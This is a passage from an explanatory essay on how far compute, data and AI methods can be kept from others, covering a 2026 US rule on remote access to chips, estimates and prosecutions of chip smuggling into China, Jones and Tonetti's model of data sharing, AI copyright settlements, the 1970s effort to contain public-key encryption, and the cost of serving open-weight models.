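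The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts supplying a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS decides applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The threat of withholding future chips is serious for operators that plan to grow, but less so for those that already have all the chips they want.

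The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers it uses. For the H100, with its 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, that gives:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The threshold is therefore equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Running for a year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform:

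758 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

With 758 H100s, training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would take 12 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years, compared with 29 days on 100,000 H100s. Renting 758 H100s for a year would cost about $18 million at the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour each. The rule therefore allows enough compute for universities and small companies, but not for a leading laboratory's training runs.

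Fewer chips will fit under the threshold as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach the threshold. BIS would have to raise it to keep allowing the same number of chips, though a fixed threshold has the advantage of keeping the permitted amount of computing roughly the same.

The limit applies to the combined compute of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool machines, share jobs and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would apparently stay below the limit at every one. It could not easily train one large model across them, because training needs fast connections between chips, and connecting the sites would make them count as one. But it could put a copy of a finished model at each site and answer users' requests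 from all ten, so the limit restricts training more than inference. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run inference abroad, according to a news site's summary of its work, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or posts on social media, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption probably matters a lot to companies like ByteDance. It also complicates enforcement, because the same chip can rank videos and later train a language model. A provider can check where a customer is headquartered when it opens the account, but to apply the exemption properly it would have to monitor what the customer uses the chips for.

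The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the shipments are reported, which Stan says must happen monthly. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced, along with its control on model weights.

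*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), reports that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This leaves a large gap in export controls. A bill to extend the controls to remote access more generally has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

### How many chips get through

Restrictions at the point of sale have not stopped large numbers of chips from reaching excluded buyers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

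Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling combines two approaches. The first adds up the chips that reportedly left the legal supply chain, according to indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false or overstated allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gives about 700,000.

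The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty. Assuming all 282,000 chips in the known cases reached China, the true total would be about 350,000 if the authorities and the press had found 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to hide than tax evasion, and nobody has good evidence on which.

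Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in total, although CNAS warned that the data was probably unreliable. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work.

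Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it sends them, and many servers travel through a third country. The prices are more suspicious, since servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers.

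SemiAnalysis believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. This number is above Epoch AI's median estimate but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Small purchases also get past the controls, so a laboratory that needs eight chips may be able to buy them even if the controls keep its country from assembling 100,000. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

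None of these figures includes computing that Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally legal until the November rule.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought some very large cases, but courts have decided few of them:

| Case | Alleged scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges and awaits trial |
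| California technology company | More than $300 million | Owner under arrest |
| Hao Global | About 1,800 H100-equivalents | Plea deal |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation |

The biggest smuggling case concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. A contractor pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, and the co-founder's trial will begin in March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). An investigation led by Supermicro's board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The servers in the alleged scheme were worth $2.5 billion in total. The original indictment stated explicitly that $510 million worth had reached China, but it also said that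 most of the servers had gone there.

The servers in the California case also contained export-controlled Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

On 8 December, prosecutors announced new charges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (US Department of Justice, 2026). Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that the defendants now include the owner of a firm that supplies parts for Chinese missiles and radar, and that the indictment connects Megaspeed to the alleged conspiracy.

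That connection could affect the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's count of known cases includes 141,000 H100-equivalents from Supermicro and 111,000 from Megaspeed, almost 90% of the total of 282,000. Epoch AI added the two figures together because the cases appeared to involve different buyers. If some of the chips are the same, the count is too high, and with complete overlap it would fall to 171,000.

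### Objections, enforcement and cost

The chip industry has long argued that such controls cover too much. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, called the AI Diffusion Rule "poorly calibrated" and said it would restrict a vast array of mainstream products, regardless of their use or how few a customer bought. The new rule avoids part of that criticism because its controls on remote access apply only above a threshold and only to certain customers. Its licence requirement for the five countries is broader, because it applies to any buyer there without an American headquarters.

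Data-centre operators complain instead that many of them built their businesses while BIS's official position was that renting out compute was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main issues.

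AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, companies have already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule. Some of those projects may go ahead with other customers, so the eventual loss could be much smaller.

The government may also enforce the rule inconsistently, because even after an inspector finds the missing chips, enforcement can depend on a political decision. According to BIS's own press release, BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. The Treasury Secretary had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China.

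The headquarters test may be hard to apply. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the new licences for the five countries, so BIS will depend on exporters' monthly reports to find out whether the chips stay with the companies that bought them.

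Excluding people from compute therefore takes deliberate work and money. Manufacturers pay for checks on their customers, cloud providers for record keeping, and governments for inspectors and prosecutors, while every seller in the supply chain gives up some sales. These measures raise the price of chips for the people they are meant to exclude. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, buyers in China paid about 1.3 and 2.1 times the manufacturer's price. A rich company can afford that markup on a few thousand chips, but on a million it would add tens of billions of dollars, even if smugglers could find that many.

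Exclusion can also recover after chips are smuggled, because newer chips far outperform them within a few years. Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had about three times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. A country that relies on smuggling has to keep smuggling to keep up, and each shipment gives the authorities another chance to stop it.

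## Data: non-rival and partly excludable

One copy of a dataset can supply a thousand laboratories, whereas a smuggler would have to move a thousand sets of chips to equip them. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, collects billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. OpenAI used the archive to train GPT-3, and Meta used it for the first Llama model. Meta's use did not reduce the data available to OpenAI, and other developers can still train on all of the pages.

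Data can still lose quality. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) describes a market in which AI-written text gradually contaminates what developers collect, making text written by people more valuable. This contamination comes from what people publish and doesn't depend on how many developers train on the text, so an archive from 2020 stays just as clean however many developers use it.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

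*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019; later version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020) distinguishes data from ideas, though both are non-rival. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, such as the software that drives a car. Data is other information that helps to make things, such as recordings of people driving.

In the model, a firm's output Y depends on the data it uses, D, and its labour, L:

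Y = D^η × L

The exponent η measures how strongly output depends on data, and the paper sets it at 0.06. Doubling the data raises output by about 4%. Doubling the labour doubles output, and doubling both multiplies it by 2^1.06, or about 2.08. These are increasing returns of the kind Romer found for designs.

A firm can get more data by collecting it or by using other firms' data. If each sale generates one unit of data, a firm has:

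D = αxY + (1 − α)sNY

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm uses, s is the share that firms pass on to others, N is the number of firms, and α is the weight of a firm's own data.

Leaving α aside, suppose that ten firms each collect one unit of data. Because data is non-rival, sharing lets each firm use all ten units, whereas sharing a rival good would give them at most one unit each on average. Since 10^0.06 is about 1.15, each firm produces 15% more with the same workers. With a hundred firms, the gain is 32%. Higher output also brings more sales and therefore more data, which raises the effective exponent slightly, from η = 0.06 to η/(1 − η), or 0.064.

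Firms limit how much data they sell because the data helps competitors replace them. In the paper's main example, a firm that shares a fraction s of its data faces a 0.2s² chance per year of losing its market to a newcomer. A firm that shares all its data therefore faces a 20% chance each year and has an expected life of five years. The firm sells data until the revenue from selling a little more no longer covers the added risk. But when a newcomer takes over, consumers can still buy the product, and the old shareholders' loss is the new owner's gain. Firms therefore share less data than would be best for society.

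Consumers who own their data don't face that risk. Jones and Tonetti give the example of Tesla drivers, who could sell their driving data to Waymo as well as to Tesla. The drivers would pay more for the car but could earn some of that back by selling their data. They would hold back some data to protect their privacy, and a little more because firms with monopoly power pay too low a price for it.

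The working paper compares three arrangements with the choice of an ideal planner who weighs consumption against privacy:

| Who controls data | Share used by other firms | Consumption | Growth per year | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 | 0.79% | 1 |
| Consumers | 49% | 44.7 | 0.79% | 0.995 |
| Firms | 13% | 40.7 | 0.79% | 0.925 |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 22.4 | 0.67% | 0.396 |

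A welfare of 0.925 means people are as well off as they would be under the planner with 7.5% less consumption. In slides for a talk in March 2020, Jones and Tonetti gave 0.989, 0.892 and 0.343 for the same three arrangements, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The slides list η as 0.06, but their sharing and growth figures fit 0.08, which probably explains part of the difference in welfare figures.

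### Where the welfare numbers come from

Jones and Tonetti present these figures as an illustration of the forces in their model. They chose η by guessing that data accounts for no more than about 5% of GDP. They also assume that sharing everything about everyone would be as bad as losing 10% of consumption. When they varied the privacy cost and the risk of displacement over a wide range, consumer ownership never did more than 0.7% worse than firm ownership, and it usually did better.

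How far a ban reduces consumption depends heavily on how many firms can learn from each other's data. The example has about 100,000 firms, and the paper assumes that each one's data is equally useful to all the others. A firm therefore has about 56,000 times as much useful data under the planner as under a ban. Raising 56,000 to the power 0.064 gives about 2, which accounts for nearly all the fall in consumption. If only 100 firms could learn from each other's data, the same formula would give about 1.3, and a ban would cut consumption by about 23% instead of half.

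Most of the gain in consumption also comes from the first bit of sharing. Consumption rises by 82% from the ban to firm ownership, where firms share only 13% of their data, and by another 11% from firm ownership to the planner's choice. So the model is a much stronger argument against banning data sales than for forcing firms to sell more.

Consumer ownership does so well partly because the model doesn't allow exclusive deals. If drivers could promise their data to Tesla alone, Tesla would pay them to do so, and the data would be shared no more widely than before. A law that gave people ownership of their data would probably have to restrict such contracts too.

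### Use and competitive value

The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, objects that data often isn't much use to other firms. It cites a study that asked engineers and executives how they would use exported Facebook data to build a competitor, and compared the task to rebuilding an office block from its furniture. Assessors valued the loyalty programme of Caesars, a casino company, at nearly $1 billion, but a buyer would have struggled to merge it with the buyer's own programme.

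This is a good reason to doubt the assumption that 100,000 firms can all learn from each other. The centre goes too far when it says the model becomes undefined without shared data, because each firm would still have its own data, as it does under the ban. The objection also applies less to AI developers, who train similar models on similar text.

AI developers more commonly worry that data is worth less once competitors have it. They now buy a lot of data as reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks, such as fixing software or keeping accounts, where a model practises and receives a score. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Invisible Technologies, which sells training data, says exclusive environments cost four to five times as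 much as non-exclusive ones. It argues that an environment any competitor can license is only a training input and gives a developer no advantage.

Suppose an ordinary licence to an environment costs $200,000 and an exclusive one costs $900,000. A model learns just as much under either licence, so a buyer who pays the extra $700,000 must think it is worth at least that much to keep competitors from using the environment. The seller charges more for exclusivity because it gives up other sales, and with five or more ordinary customers it would earn more by refusing exclusivity. The environment is non-rival under either licence, so the exclusive licence denies other laboratories something that would have cost almost nothing to give them.

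Even a list of the data a laboratory buys can have competitive value. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, other laboratories then switched suppliers so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most.

### Keeping others out

The simplest way to exclude people from data is to keep it secret. Jones and Tonetti suggest that this may be easier with data than with ideas. Engineers who change jobs take ideas with them, but they cannot memorise billions of driving records, and a company can encrypt its files and monitor who opens them.

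An owner that sells data can use a contract to restrict what the buyer does with it. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it does not stop a stranger from using a leaked copy. Copyright binds strangers too, though it has exceptions and does not protect bare facts.

Privacy law gives people some control over data about them. California, for example, lets consumers opt out of having their data sold. Jones and Tonetti warn that such a law could have much the same effect as a ban on data sales, because consumers lose privacy when their data is sold but get no share of the price.

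Website owners also try to keep out crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically. A file called robots.txt lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, but their operators can ignore it. Blocking a crawler's network address or requiring a login works better. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Blocking stops future visits but doesn't affect the copies that developers already have.

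### What copyright covers

American copyright law has so far restricted AI developers' use of pirated copies more than their use of the works themselves. Anthropic trained models on books it had bought, and also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but he did not extend this to the pirated copies, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

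Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. That is about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, says the settlement does not license future training. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that three appeals followed, which may delay payment.

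If other courts follow Alsup, a developer can train on a book for the price of one copy. At an assumed $20 each, all 482,460 books would cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement. Each book's author would receive the usual royalty on one sale, however much the developer earned from the model.

Other courts may not follow him. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Ross Intelligence's fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' competing service. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to chatbot developers, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group for rightsholders. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach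 Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the question was still open in November.

### Paid licences

While the law is unsettled, a licence protects a developer from lawsuits. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Google agreed in October 2026 to pay CNN for content to train its AI, according to *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* (Keys, 2026). *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported in November that the magazine publisher had signed a multi-year licence with Meta.

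But training is becoming a smaller part of such deals, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026), which draws on a log kept by Rob Kelly, who tracks the market. For example, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product retrieves or displays, and whether it credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

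Excludability probably explains some of this change. A developer that already has a newspaper's archive doesn't need to buy it again, and the newspaper cannot take it back. But the newspaper can still cut off access to new articles.

Individual authors have little bargaining power over training, but a large publisher or a collective could have more. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that one work in a huge training set is often worth almost nothing to the developer, so licensing works one by one may not be practical. Jones and Tonetti's exponent roughly implies that if 482,460 books were equally useful, losing one would cut output by about one part in eight million, while losing half would cut it by about 4%.

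### The copy problem

A buyer of data can resell copies of it. Suppose ten laboratories would each pay $1 million for a dataset. The first to buy it can offer copies to the other nine for less, and each new buyer can undercut the last. The price soon falls towards the cost of copying a file.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, an ordinary competitive market for data cannot exist, because traders who could buy and resell data at the going price would buy one copy and sell it endlessly. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that a single intermediary handles all sales and makes no profit, because a competitor would replace it if it charged more.

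Data sellers have to rely on contracts that forbid resale. They can also plant a few fake records in each customer's copy, so that they can trace a leaked file to the customer who leaked it. Keeping the data on the seller's own machines and letting customers run programs on it there is safer, but a developer training a large model usually needs the data next to its own chips.

Data is even harder to withdraw after training. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated files and every copy made from them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), Anthropic must do this within 30 days of the final judgment, or of the end of any duty to preserve evidence, and certify it in writing. The settlement does not affect other people's copies of the pirate libraries. One author also asked for Anthropic's AI models to be deleted, but the court said this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic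 had stated that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on the pirated libraries.

Deleting the file of a disputed book does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The only sure way to remove the book's influence is to retrain the model without it. At October 2026 rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $190 million to $250 million, compared with a payment of $3,000 for the book. Researchers are working on cheaper ways to remove such influence, but it is hard to check that none remains. Competitors can also train on the model's outputs, which carry some of what it learned.

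### Web text, user records and purpose-made data

Excludability varies greatly between kinds of data:

| | Public web text | User records | Purpose-made training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | News articles | Driving recordings | Scored accounting exercises |
| Who can exclude others | The website, in part | The company that holds them | The maker and its customers |
| Main weakness | Many copies already exist | Breaches | Resale and leaks |
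| Cost of producing it | Already spent | Low, as a by-product of a service | High, and paid in advance |

Some data fits more than one column. Anyone can read Reddit's posts, but Google signed a $60 million deal for them in 2024, an example cited in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). Reddit sold the licence, although its users had written the posts. This fits Jones and Tonetti's account of data owned by firms, in which a firm that doesn't expect the buyers of its data to displace it has little reason to hoard the data, and may even sell more than its users would like. Tesla has more reason to withhold driving data from Waymo, a competitor that might displace it.

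### Whether to share more widely

Wider sharing of data wastes nothing technically, but it can harm the people whom the data describes and discourage others from producing more.

Jones and Tonetti's model includes the harm to privacy but not the cost of producing data, because every sale in the model generates data for free. This assumption is reasonable for driving recordings, since people would drive anyway, but not for data that a company has to pay experts to write.

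Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make and would be worth $3 million to each of five laboratories. If one laboratory made it and had to share it for free, that laboratory would lose $7 million, so none would make it. If it could charge the other four $2.5 million each, it would come out $3 million ahead. But a sixth laboratory, to which the data was worth only $1 million, would go without, even though an extra copy would cost almost nothing to make.

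A government could avoid this trade-off by paying for the dataset and giving it away, as governments already do with census tables and economic statistics. But it would have to judge in advance which datasets were worth making. Forcing companies to share data they already have is cheaper for the government, but Jones and Tonetti warn in their slides that companies may respond by collecting less. They suggest limiting compulsory sharing to special cases, such as safety data after a plane crash.

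Medical records are a harder case. Jones and Tonetti point out that software trained on skin images from every hospital would diagnose cancer better than software trained on one hospital's patients. The images are a by-product of treatment, so sharing them would do little to discourage hospitals from collecting them. But a leak could expose patients permanently, so hospitals could instead let approved researchers train models on a secure shared system without downloading the images. Someone would have to pay for that system and decide who may use it, and its accelerators would be rival, unlike the images.

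## Algorithms and trained models: cheap to copy, costly to run

An algorithm is usually far smaller than a dataset, which makes it harder to keep secret. A better training method may fit into a few pages. A trained model is larger, but it is still a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate in minutes. Running the model, however, takes accelerator time for every answer.

### How companies withhold methods

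The cheapest way to withhold a method is not to publish it. If the owner also takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret, trade-secret law lets them sue an employee who passes it on or a competitor who steals it, but not someone who works it out independently.

A patent excludes even independent inventors, generally for twenty years from filing. In return, the owner must publish the method. The owner may never learn who is using it, because competitors train their models in private. Google holds a patent on the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, yet OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have all built models on it.

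Much of what a laboratory knows is in its employees' heads, and they take it with them when they leave. All eight researchers who introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper eventually left Google. A laboratory can require employees to sign confidentiality agreements and show each team only the work it needs, though teams that can't see each other's results will repeat some of each other's mistakes. Some employers also use non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a time, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of them.

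The US government has assumed that algorithms are hard to keep secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes basic model designs and their code as often already public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

### The attempt to contain public-key encryption

Until the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, had a near-monopoly on American cryptography. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that the NSA regarded the technique as classified even though it accepted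 that the two had used no classified material.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical version, known as RSA. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, n, along with another number, e. A sender turns a message m into a coded message c, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n:

c = m^e mod n

The recipient reverses this with a private number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1):

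m = c^d mod n

With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33. If e is 3, then d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. To decrypt it, the recipient divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves 4. Real keys use primes so long that an eavesdropper cannot feasibly recover them from n. The method fits on a postcard, so it was very hard to contain once anyone outside the government had thought of it.

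In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers in a letter that articles on encryption might break arms export laws. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but told Hellman that the university couldn't go to jail for him. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself so that he, as a tenured professor, would face any prosecution, but the government took no action.

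*Scientific American* had meanwhile described RSA in its August issue, and the MIT researchers offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. About 7,000 people sent one. According to *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023), the copies did not go out until December, apparently because of the legal scare.

The official measures achieved little more. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face two years in prison, then withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history. The agency had also approved the government grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. He had not yet made the discovery, and his proposal was too general for the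 agency's reviewers to see a threat.

Inman settled for voluntary review, in which authors sent their papers to the NSA and to journals at the same time. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The system lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Wallerstein left open whether other fields could use the system, but noted that cryptography was unusually small, with only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. AI researchers now post more papers in a day than cryptographers then produced in a year.

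James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had discovered both the Diffie–Hellman technique and what became RSA by the mid-1970s, as Bomgardner explains in *Non-Secret Encryption*. GCHQ kept their papers secret for more than twenty years, until 1997, but outsiders found the same methods within about four. Secrecy can keep people from reading a document without keeping them from discovering the idea in it themselves. Nobody can rediscover a hospital's patient records in this way, so data is easier to withhold than a method if the owner guards both equally well.

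The NSA had more success influencing which methods people used. It persuaded IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks adopted widely, from 64 bits to 56, leaving a codebreaker 1/256 as many possible keys to try. Inman later said that strong encryption had spread more slowly, and publication had done less damage, than he had feared. A 1982 review, cited in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), had already concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American security.

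### How fast AI methods spread

Published methods can reach competitors within months. Google's researchers described the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released the first GPT model, built on the same design, a year later.

Secret methods seem to spread quickly too. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, but published few details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, previewed a similar model ten weeks later. In January 2025 it released a finished version, R1, with open weights and a paper from which other laboratories could learn the training method.

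Ten weeks is probably too short for DeepSeek to have started from nothing. Several laboratories were already working on the idea, and all of them learned from o1's release that it was worth pursuing. A company can keep its method secret, but once it sells the product, competitors know that a working method exists, which spares them months of work on approaches that fail.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. This gap measures performance, so it gives only indirect evidence about methods. A laboratory might catch up by using a different method, using more computing power, or training on a competitor's outputs. It might also know the competitor's method but lack the accelerators to use it.

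### What it takes to find a method

Any number of laboratories can use an algorithmic improvement at once, but discovering and testing it takes accelerator time that nobody else can use, in amounts that vary enormously. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett listed 36 improvements in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. About half could have been developed on eight H100s or fewer. At the mid-October rent of $2.74 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month, which a university department could afford.

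However, for the improvements that needed substantial computing power, the amount required doubled each year. Barnett's list also includes only ideas that worked, while a laboratory has to pay for the failures too. An improvement that helps a small model may also not help a large one.

Suppose a laboratory tests each promising idea with 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. At the utilisation assumed earlier, one test takes about 700,000 accelerator-hours and costs $1.9 million. A hundred tests use as much compute as the full run and may yield only five or six improvements. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip the other 94 or 95 tests.

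Real laboratories appear to spend heavily on such experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

Economists disagree about how well additional researchers could substitute for chips. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and compute could easily replace each other. When they allowed for the growing size of the models on which laboratories must test ideas, extra researchers were of little use without extra compute. Data on four companies over eleven years is not enough to show which version of the analysis is right.

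If the second model is right, restricting a country's chips also slows its discovery of methods, though it could still use methods published elsewhere. If the first is right, a country with plenty of good researchers (or AI systems that can do their work) could discover most of the methods it needs on modest hardware. Barnett's findings suggest that the first model is right for the half of his list that took less compute to develop.

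### The hardware behind an open-weight model

Kimi K2.6, the trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's serving example, takes up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven could just hold the weights. In practice, an operator would use a standard server with eight, which leaves about 140 gigabytes for users' text and the model's intermediate results. At $2.74 an hour per chip, the server costs $22 an hour, or about $190,000 a year.

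That is a lot for a household but very little for a company or a government. The November rule's threshold of about 758 H100s is enough for 94 of these servers. Controls at that level restrict how many people can use a large open-weight model at once, but they do not stop anyone from running one.

The hardware needed to serve a million users depends mainly on what they do. The table below is based on Epoch AI's estimate that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second, and on the assumption that traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average. For coding agents, which read long files before they write, the assumed output per rack is a fifth of that estimate. Costs are calculated from the B200's late-November rental price of $9.07 an hour per chip.

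| What a million people do | Tokens per second at peak | Racks | Chips | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive 20,000 tokens of chat each per day | 0.7 million | 2 | 144 | $31,000 |
| Read answers at the same moment, all day | 35 million | 88 | 6,336 | $1.4 million |
| Run coding agents that write a million tokens each per day | 35 million | 434 | 31,248 | $6.8 million |

The chat service costs about three cents per person per day and the coding agents nearly $7. An operator could lower both costs by using a smaller model or delaying the agents' work until night. But every row requires the same 500-gigabyte file, and an operator that already has one copy can make more for almost nothing.

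### Secret weights and hosted services

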